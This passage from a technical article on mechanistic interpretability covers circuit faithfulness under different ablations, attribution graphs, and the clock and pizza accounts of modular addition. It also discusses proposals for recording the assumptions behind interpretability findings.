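where each term is the model's score on the task, such as its margin between the right and wrong answers. They also calculate completeness, which replaces "circuit only" with the score when the circuit is the only part ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If backup parts take over, as they did in GPT-2 small, completeness stays above 0.

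Both numbers depend on the ablation. Suppose a model's preference for "are" over "is" equals ReLU(*s* + *t* − 2), where unit *s* is 3 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and unit *t* is 2 on every prompt. The table shows how a circuit that contains only *s* scores on a plural prompt when half of all prompts are plural.

| Ablated units take | Circuit only | Everything ablated | Whole model | Faithfulness |
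|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their average | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Zero | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |

Unit *t* carries no information about the subject, but the sum is too small without it. Averaging leaves *t* at 2, so the score doesn't show that *t* is missing from the circuit. Averages are suitable for finding the parts that distinguish plural from singular. Zeros also reveal parts that the computation needs on every prompt, but they can push the network into states it never normally reaches.

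A faithfulness of 0.9 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which ablation they used. Evaluation has been a weak point across the field. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 paper by Miller and co-authors as part of the evidence that many common interpretations are imprecise or incomplete.

### Attribution graphs

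In March 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which describe how a model produces its output on a single prompt. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input as a sum of a few dictionary directions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. They proceed as follows:

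1. Train the transcoder. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Put it in place of the MLPs. This gives a "replacement model" made of features instead of neurons.
3. Run the original model on one prompt, and add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes". The outputs then match exactly.
4. Freeze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from that run.
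5. Draw an edge from each active feature to the later features it affects. The edge's strength is the source's activation times the weight between the two.
6. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output, and group similar features by hand.

Step 4 makes the contributions additive. If two features have activations of 2 and 3, and their weights to a third feature are 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 1 and −0.6, for a total of 0.4. The researchers built the graph to be linear in this sense, so its linearity is not evidence that the model as a whole is linear.

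A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms. Without the error nodes, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, excluding those on which the original was very confident. The researchers therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

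When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, for example, the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, and reversing the "ends in 9" features changed it to 91. Both answers stayed in the nineties, which supports the claim that separate paths handle the last digit and the size. The results don't support the more detailed explanation that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. That would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second answer should then have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

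Across many graphs, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after an intervention but became much worse over later layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than a path through the whole model.

Freezing attention also leaves out part of the explanation. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph shows a feature for "(b)" leading to the answer "B", but not how the model selected 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention weights. In another case, the graph for a disguised malware request consisted almost entirely of error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal's source.

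The edges also depend on the choice of dictionary. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merges them into features at layer 1. Its graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes the process if the original model strengthens "Copenhagen" layer by layer.

Circuit descriptions may lose some structure altogether. In a replication by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others report that transcoders can "shatter" geometry. Attribution graphs for addition contain lookup-table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, rather than Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix. As with the days of the week, the two descriptions needn't conflict. But a graph records what happened on one sum, so someone who saw only the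 graph would probably not discover a rule that covers all sums.

### One behaviour in two bases

Arora and colleagues trace circuits in MLP neurons, so their method needs no dictionary and has no reconstruction error. They score each neuron by the difference in its activation between two contrasting prompts, multiplied by a gradient that estimates how strongly the neuron affects the output.

Ordinary gradients can mislead on curved functions. For example, SiLU(*z*) = *z* × σ(*z*) is −0.28 at *z* = −1.28, but its slope there is zero, so a gradient would give the input no credit. Arora and colleagues use RelP, which holds σ(*z*) at its value on the prompt, here 0.22. The function becomes the straight line 0.22*z*, which credits the input with the full −0.28. RelP treats attention and normalisation in a similar way. Arora and colleagues modify the model only for the attribution step, and they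 test the finished circuit on the unmodified model.

Researchers compared neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In one pair of prompts, "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" calls for "is". They selected units using 300 pairs per template, tested them on 40 others, and ablated units by replacing their activations with averages. A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful and complete, and it was about as small as the circuit found using SAEs on the MLPs.

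Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the wrong axes, describing the MLP by its output vector, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons' contributions. Unlike the neuron axes, the output axes aren't a privileged basis. With an older attribution method, circuits on the output axes needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made of neurons.

The connections are much harder to read than the list of neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges among the top 1,000 neurons to reach just over 80% faithfulness. Two hundred neurons are enough to support a claim about which components handle agreement, but nobody could check a claim about what message every edge carries.

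Arora and colleagues' second case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic's researchers had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups Anthropic had reported: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

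| Kind of claim | Agreement between the two circuits |
|---|---|
| Component | Not testable, because both the models and the units differ |
| Message | The same six groups |
| Algorithm | Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin |

The agreement on messages is weaker evidence than it seems, because Arora and colleagues were replicating a published result and so knew which groups to look for, and because they left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram. The interventions are more convincing. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, as the two-step account predicts. Changing any of the other groups except "state" also changed the top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

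The agreement between the two methods shows that the two-step account doesn't depend on one dictionary or one model. It can't support any claim about how the model computes which earlier words to draw information from, because both methods freeze attention when they attribute the output to units.

### Connections read from the weights

An attribution graph covers only one prompt. A circuit read directly from the model's weights would be more general, because the weights are the same for every prompt. But overlapping directions in the residual stream create interference weights, which are connections between interpretable units that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that the main reason for studying attribution graphs was to avoid these weights.

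Turner and colleagues rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output is the one to "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes predictions worse whenever it affects them. A researcher who trusted the largest weights would report a spelling rule that the training text gave the model no reason to learn.

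Each weight was measured in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the weight is removed. The "utions" weight was harmful and roughly a thousandth as effective as the best weights from "IN". Most of the top weights by effectiveness led to plausible capitalised continuations, such as "T" and "E".

A weight can also mislead when another path cancels its effect. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect. The two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount, so the direct weights alone could wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position.

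Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. That still leaves around 100 million weights, even though the model is very small. In a random sample, about half the weights were helpful on average, so a better filter wouldn't reduce the number enough to make the model readable. Turner and colleagues suspect they need a better basis, because the same model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another.

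### Adding on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow stricter tests because researchers can run every possible input. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They concluded that the transformer places the numbers on circles and adds their angles, an algorithm later researchers named the clock.

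On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To compute (5 + 9) mod 12, place 5 at 150 degrees and 9 at 270 degrees:

5 → (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5)

9 → (cos 270°, sin 270°) = (0, −1)

The angle-sum formulas multiply these coordinates:

cos(150° + 270°) = (−0.87 × 0) − (0.5 × −1) = 0.5

sin(150° + 270°) = (0.5 × 0) + (−0.87 × −1) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The score for each possible answer *c* is cos(60° − 30° × *c*), which is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8. On a larger clock, the neighbours' scores are closer to the right answer's, so the network adds the scores from several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds, or frequencies.

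This circuit is among the best supported by evidence. The trained network used five frequencies. Removing them reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The cosine and sine of the summed angle were also readable from the MLP neurons, with more than 90% of the variance explained.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) showed that the same task has another solution. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 5 and 9, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle at 210 degrees. The averages of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the same line through the centre. Any average not at the centre itself is at 30 or 210 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 60 degrees.

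The network can double the angle approximately with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since |*z*| = ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*):

|*x*| − |*y*| = 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18

(|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|) ÷ √2 = (0.68 − 0.18) ÷ √2 = 0.35

The point (0.18, 0.35) is at about 63 degrees, which is closest to 2 o'clock.

Unlike the clock, the pizza gives a weaker score when the two inputs are far apart, because their average is closer to the centre.

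| Sum | Average of the two points | Clock's score for the answer 2 | Pizza's score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 9 | (−0.43, −0.25) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with constant attention. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores depended much less on the distance between the inputs, so they classified that network as a clock.

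### What the later accounts kept

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that classification in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and examined the inputs to all the neurons with the same frequency. These points should lie on a circle in a clock and fill a disc in a pizza. They filled a disc in both networks, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks.

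This is consistent with the 2023 measurements. Nanda and colleagues read the summed angle from the neurons after the ReLU, and the pizza algorithm also produces that angle there. The explanation of how the network computes the angle has changed. Zhong and colleagues' two networks still differ in how strongly their scores depend on the distance between the inputs, but that difference no longer necessarily means that they use different algorithms.

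McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, to add 5 and 9 modulo 12, note that the sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use, but each frequency can still favour some answers over others, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

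The clock, the pizza and this general account share the same core measurements: the network's answers, the circles in its number vectors, the small set of frequencies, and the effect of removing those frequencies. They differ on how the network gets from the circles to the answer.

Multiplication shows the importance of the basis. Networks trained to multiply numbers seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the axes that researchers had used, which suit addition. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 if we keep only the remainder after division by 7:

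| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so they can be multiplied by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁵, which equals 5, the same as 12 mod 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the network's representation became sparse and its neurons separated by frequency. The network was adding exponents on a circle, although it had looked too complicated to explain before the numbers were rearranged.

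### Combining shuffles

The same kind of dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and the network has to output the single shuffle equivalent to doing two in a row. Mathematicians call a collection of operations like this a group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, and that the algorithm for modular addition is a special case of this method.

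*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. It explained the same networks by cosets, which are sets of shuffles that share a property, such as moving the card in position 1 to position 3. If one shuffle moves position 1 to position 3 and the next moves position 3 to position 2, the combination moves position 1 to position 2. A few facts like this are enough to identify the combined shuffle without matrices. But the study agreed that the weights the matrix account identified were essential to the network's performance.

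Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by finding that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors the network has learned. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and a shuffle rearranges them the same way it rearranges the cards. The connection with matrices was therefore real, but the network doesn't need to multiply matrices.

They also tested the explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation, calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others, and puts an upper bound on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and no score differs by more than 2, it still wins by at least 1. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but it will be weak.

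For 45% of the networks trained on five-card shuffles, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and did so three times faster than trying every pair. The researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete, or the calculation may underestimate the network's accuracy.

### Component, message and algorithm claims

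| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Component: ablating these parts removes the behaviour | Stands | It is a measurement for the tested prompts and the chosen ablation |
| Component: these parts are *the* circuit | Narrowed | Another basis or ablation gives a different list |
| Message: A passes X to B | Narrowed | It holds where changing X has the predicted effect, and most edges in a large graph have no such test |
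| Message: a large weight from A to B is part of a circuit | Withdrawn, unless data support it | Large weights can be irrelevant, harmful or cancelled by another path |
| Algorithm: the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin | Stands for now | Interventions support it, and researchers found the same steps in two models and two bases |
| Algorithm: the addition network multiplies coordinates like a clock | Reinterpreted | The circles and frequencies remain, but averaging and ReLUs can produce the summed angle |
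| Algorithm: the shuffle network multiplies matrices | Reinterpreted | The same weights matter, but they permute a set of learned vectors |

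## How to record what a finding depends on

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute over shuffle networks as a warning. Two peer-reviewed papers contradicted each other, and readers had no good way to choose between them until a third paper found that both were partly right. Barez and colleagues also want the field to establish reporting practices. Two proposals from September 2026 specify what a claim about a representation must include.

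### Model, location, feature and test data

Lee and colleagues define a linear representation relative to a model, a location in it, a feature and a population of inputs. Their Definition 4 has one part for formation and one for use. A model linearly represents a feature if some *W* and *b* exist for which

average over inputs *x* from *D* of ℓ(*W* · emb(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
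|---|---|---|
| *M* | The model | One particular 8-billion-parameter model |
| *l* | The location | The residual stream after layer 10, at the last token |
| *D* | The evaluation distribution, or population of inputs | Sentences from news articles |
| *y*(*x*) | The feature's correct value for input *x* | 1 for French, 0 for any other language |
| emb(*x*) | The activation of *M* at *l* for input *x* | A list of 4,096 numbers |
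| *W*, *b* | The weights and constants of a linear probe | A direction and a threshold |
| ℓ | The loss, or penalty for a wrong reading | 1 for a mistake, 0 otherwise |
| *ε* | The tolerance | 0.02 |

The feature specification consists of the set of possible values, the rule *y*, the loss and the tolerance. With the loss in the table, the average loss is the probe's error rate. If the probe misclassifies 15 of 1,000 sentences, the average is 0.015 and the claim passes. For a quantity such as a character count, the loss could be the squared error instead.

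The second part covers use. The researcher specifies an intervention that changes the feature in the activation, such as adding a steering vector or swapping in part of another input's activation. The model uses the representation if the intervention changes its output correspondingly. Shifting the example activation from English to French should make the model continue in French.

The definition is testable, but it leaves two gaps. It sets a tolerance for the formation part but not for the use part, so researchers still have to decide how much of the expected change is enough. It also requires that a suitable probe exist. Finding one good probe is enough to show this, apart from sampling error, but a bad probe might only mean that training failed to find a better one. A claim that a feature is *not* linearly represented therefore needs more support than a single failed probe.

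### Coordinates, procedure and conclusion

The reporting principle in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concerns how researchers get from activations to a conclusion. A study should state:

- the object it concerns, such as a steering vector, a probe or a subspace, and the changes of coordinates that count as mere redescription
- the procedure that produces the object, and why it gives the same object, suitably converted, after any of those changes
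- the property that the researchers finally assert, which has to remain true after the changes
- the reading point, meaning the place in the network where the researchers recorded the activations
- whether the analysis as a whole still meets these conditions when it has several steps

In symbols, *g* is a change of coordinates, *φ* the representation, *F* the procedure and *P* the asserted property. The conditions are

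*F*(*g* · *φ*) = *g* · *F*(*φ*) and *P*(*g* · *m*) = *P*(*m*) for every object *m*

Researchers don't have to use this notation. They can record nearly everything required in a sentence like "After layer 10, the difference of means between French and English texts is perpendicular to the one between formal and informal texts, using ordinary angles." The mention of angles shows that the claim stays true if the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor.

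Any claim could meet the two conditions if the researcher allowed no changes of coordinates. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group of changes it survives. The architecture sets a minimum for this group, since a claim about the model has to survive every change that leaves the model's output the same.

The whole analysis needs checking as well as each step, because an early step can change what the result depends on. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (1, 1) to every activation turns them into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. But if the analysis first subtracts the average activation, the shift cancels and doesn't affect the cosine. An early step can also introduce a dependence. SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, ends with a calculation that gives the same result under any affine change. But it first discards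 the directions in which the activations vary least, and those directions depend on the coordinates, so an affine change can alter SVCCA's result.

### What the two proposals miss

The table shows which proposal would make a researcher write down the choice behind each problem.

| Problem | Lee and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A probe fails because of how the researcher labelled the feature | Yes | No |
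| A result holds only for one kind of text | Yes | No |
| A researcher treats a readable property as one the model uses | Yes | No |
| Cosines between attention keys change although the model's output doesn't | No | Yes |
| A researcher adds a probe to the activations as if it were a steering vector | No | Yes |
| Another SAE has different entries | No | No |
| A unit has several meanings | No | No |

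The last two rows affect most published feature labels. Lee and colleagues allow the activation of an SAE entry to count as the feature, which can make the formation test too easy. A ReLU entry is active when *e* · *h* + *b* is above zero, so a probe that copies *e* and *b* will predict perfectly whether the entry is active, regardless of what the entry means or how many other SAEs lack it. Yao and colleagues analyse how an SAE's reconstruction loss depends on lengths, but researchers could follow their principle without mentioning the random seed.

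*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the unstated assumptions behind causal claims that use SAEs or activation patching. For SAEs, the assumptions are that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, its entries don't split into simpler ones, each entry has one meaning, and the dictionary contains every feature that matters to the behaviour. For activation patching, they are that the circuit contains all the relevant pathways, patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and the score measures the behaviour of interest.

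Under Lin and Liu's protocol, researchers who make a causal claim should say in the abstract that it is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They should list their assumptions in a numbered section, with evidence for each. For every core assumption, they should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a result that would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions would change if an assumption were false. Lin and Liu propose this because a faithfulness score measures what changed after an intervention but doesn't show that the change identifies one mechanism.

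Lin and Liu report that none of the 10 papers they audited had a dedicated section on such assumptions, and that a larger audit of 30 papers found none either. The larger audit adds little evidence because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the smaller audit shows that prominent papers omit the section but not how common the omission is.

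### Matching the wording to the evidence

Researchers can list their assumptions correctly and still overstate the conclusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts both evidence and claims into three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened on a particular input. The paper's checklist covers the quantity measured, the levels of the evidence and the claim, and whether the evidence is strong enough for the claim. It also covers which alternatives remain, what the researchers varied, and the limits of the finding's scope, which might be "GPT-2 small, English subject–verb agreement".

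A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that readers could take about half the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. Language models coded the claims, and their agreement was moderate. When seven models applied the same instructions, the share of claims coded as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%.

The word "encodes" shows why the coding is hard. The checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, but the pilot's instructions put "encodes" at the highest level. Someone who trains a probe and writes "layer 8 encodes number" would therefore pass the checklist but be coded in the pilot as overstating the evidence by two levels. Lee and colleagues' distinction avoids this ambiguity by requiring the researcher to say whether "encodes" refers to formation or use.

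### Recording the settings

The results in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) suggest that a record should also include the settings of the analysis. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems must file documentation on how those systems work, and Mahale asks whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, varying the ablation, the score, the size threshold and four other choices. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

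The main measure is the flip rate, the probability that two combinations give different statements. Suppose ten analyses produce "early" six times, "late" three times and "middle" once. Of the 90 ordered pairs, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 agree and 54 differ, so the flip rate is 60%. The most common statement, "early", also has a 60% share.

In the experiment, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. The score was the most influential setting, but fixing it still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

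Much of the disagreement concerns circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and the headline figure gives equal weight to all those that did, including some that few researchers would choose. The study also covers only one model and one task. Even so, a 27% chance of disagreeing about where a behaviour is located is high for evidence that someone might file with a regulator.

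Mahale proposes that anyone who files such a claim should list the defensible settings, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report the share of settings that support the claim. The claim is acceptable if this share is at least 1 − *α*, where *α* is a tolerance chosen in advance. With a tolerance of 20%, the share must be at least 80%.

Other proposals assess methods instead of individual findings. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade a method on five tiers, from basic accuracy and relevance up to predictions that new experiments confirm. Their best example is a method for finding gene interactions, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of its five suggestions. Yu helped develop all four of the graded methods. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes writing a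 card for each algorithm and use, listing the conclusions an explanation supports and those it doesn't. Grades and cards help in choosing a method, but a good method can still produce a poor finding.

### Keeping track of what falls

A list of assumptions doesn't show what happens when one of them turns out to be false. In 1986 Johan de Kleer described a program that does, called the assumption-based truth maintenance system. It stores each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. When someone retracts an assumption, the program deletes every set that contains it, and a conclusion keeps its support as long as one of its sets remains.

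Interpretability researchers could store findings in the same way. Suppose they study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, using these assumptions:

- L: the model encodes grammatical number linearly
- S: the SAE's dictionary contains the right units
- O: each dictionary entry has one meaning
- N: ablating a neuron removes only what that neuron contributes

| Finding | Sets that are enough | After retracting S |
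|---|---|---|
| The recorded scores | No assumptions needed | No change |
| This layer helps the verb agree | {L, S} or {N} | {N} |
| Entry 2,041 means "plural subject" | {L, S, O} | None |

The claim about the layer survives without the dictionary because the neuron experiment supports it separately. The label for entry 2,041 has no support left. It may still be true, but the researchers would need new evidence for it.

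The program also handles conclusions that combine several findings. If a claim needs both the layer's role and the label, the program joins each set for one with each set for the other, giving {L, S, O} and {L, S, O, N}. It drops the second set because the first is enough. The neuron experiment therefore doesn't protect the combined claim if L, S or O fails.

De Kleer's system also records contradictions as sets of assumptions that can't all be true, which fits Duhem's point about failed predictions. In the Othello case, "the model encodes the board linearly" and "black and white are the right labels" together implied that a linear probe would work. When the probe failed, the system would have marked the pair as contradictory but kept each assumption available on its own. A researcher could then have dropped the labels and kept linearity, as Nanda and colleagues did.

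Lan and colleagues propose a related system for interpretability, in which users link claims to the evidence and assumptions behind them. If an assumption fails, the system marks the dependent claim as very dubious and alerts the people who follow it. They also suggest scoring how well supported a claim is from 0 to 1, and keeping separate graphs for researchers who disagree about what it depends on. Storing alternative sets of assumptions, as de Kleer's program does, would prevent false alarms when a claim still has other support. With either system, a person still has to decide whether to narrow or reinterpret a finding, and then rewrite the claim.

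### A record for "mine or yours"

The table combines these proposals for the Othello result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Othello-GPT, with 8 layers, trained on games of random legal moves |
| Location | Formation: residual stream after layer 4. Use: more than one layer |
| Feature | Each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" |
| Test data | Held-out positions, with either player to move |
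| Loss and tolerance | Share of squares misclassified, at most 2% |
| Formation | Supported: 1.0% error |
| Use | Supported: 0.10 errors per position after flipping a disc in the activations, against 2.68 with no intervention |
| Object and coordinates | Formation: a probe, under any affine change that also converts the probe. Use: probe directions added as steering vectors, which requires a choice of angles and lengths |
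| Dictionary | None |
| Alternatives tested | Black-and-white labels with a linear probe (20.6% error) and a nonlinear probe (3.4%); interventions based on the nonlinear probe (0.12 errors) |
| Alternatives still open | The directions also carry something else; the interventions act through a dormant pathway |
| Result that would change the verdict | Formation: more than 2% error on new positions of the same kind. Use: more than 1 error per position when another team repeats the intervention |

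The tolerance and the limit of 1 error are examples. They were set after the results, so they can test only later experiments. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) explains that researchers who fix a numerical pass mark before the analysis can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

The completed table shows that the probe result concerns one layer, but the intervention needed more than one. The second part of Definition 4, as worded, concerns a single location, so the evidence for use doesn't quite fit the claim about layer 4.

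The supporting sets use three assumptions. "Clean directions" means that adding a probe's direction changes a square's owner and nothing else that matters. "Clean edits" means that the nonlinear interventions also change only the owner and nothing else that matters. "Normal pathway" means that both kinds of intervention act through parts of the model that ordinarily carry information about the board.

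| Claim | Sets that are enough |
|---|---|
| Linear probes can tell "mine" from "yours" | No assumptions needed |
| The model uses its encoding of the board to predict moves | {clean directions, normal pathway} or {clean edits, normal pathway} |
| Each direction controls one square's owner and nothing else | {clean directions, normal pathway} |

Now suppose that a new experiment shows that the directions also carry whether a disc has just changed hands. The researchers retract "clean directions" and update the record:

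| Claim | Outcome | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes can tell "mine" from "yours" | Stands | 1.0% error, as before |
| The model uses its encoding of the board to predict moves | Stands | Support now comes from the nonlinear interventions, with 0.12 errors |
| Each direction controls one square's owner and nothing else | Narrowed | Each direction affects the owner, along with recent changes |

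Every remaining set includes the assumption "normal pathway", so retracting it would leave the claim about use without support. Both kinds of intervention depend on this assumption, so they are not fully independent evidence. Swapping whole activations between games and comparing the results would therefore be a more useful next experiment than editing the board in a third way.

### Cost, unknown assumptions and formality

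Yao and colleagues accept that their principle makes some conclusions narrower and some comparisons need an extra conversion. Most of the fields take little effort to fill in, because researchers already know which model, layer, labels and seed they used. Testing the alternatives takes a lot of compute. Mahale could run thousands of analyses on GPT-2 small, but Lan and colleagues warn that exhaustive tests become impractical on the largest models. A reasonable compromise would be to test a few alternatives, chosen because they could overturn the claim.

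Language models can help with the reading. Joshi and colleagues estimate that having eight models classify their claims cost about $139, or roughly 75 cents per claim. A person should check the results, because the models often disagreed.

A more serious objection is that nobody can list an assumption they haven't noticed. Lan and colleagues say that no graph of dependencies is exhaustive. A record should therefore include plain facts about the experiment as well as assumptions. Researchers in 2022 might not have thought to write "we assume that black and white are the right labels", but they could easily have written "labels: black, white, empty". When the 2023 result appeared, anyone could then have searched for other findings based on the same labels. Similarly, few people would have listed "training with Adam doesn't affect the axes" as an assumption, but a record that names Adam as the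 optimiser lets readers find the affected results later.

Records can also become a formality. Lan and colleagues built a small tool that uses a language model to check whether an explanation of a circuit contains evidence for ten requirements. Their example passed eight and failed the two about random seeds and ties during pruning. Because the tool checks what the explanation contains, a researcher could pass the requirement on seeds by adding a sentence about them without running a good test. Lan and colleagues warn that checklists can create a false sense of rigour.

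Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should distinguish substantive entries from boilerplate. This is easiest in the field that lists results that would change the verdict. A reviewer can see immediately that "Future work may refine these findings" is empty, while another team can check an entry such as "More than 2% error on new positions".
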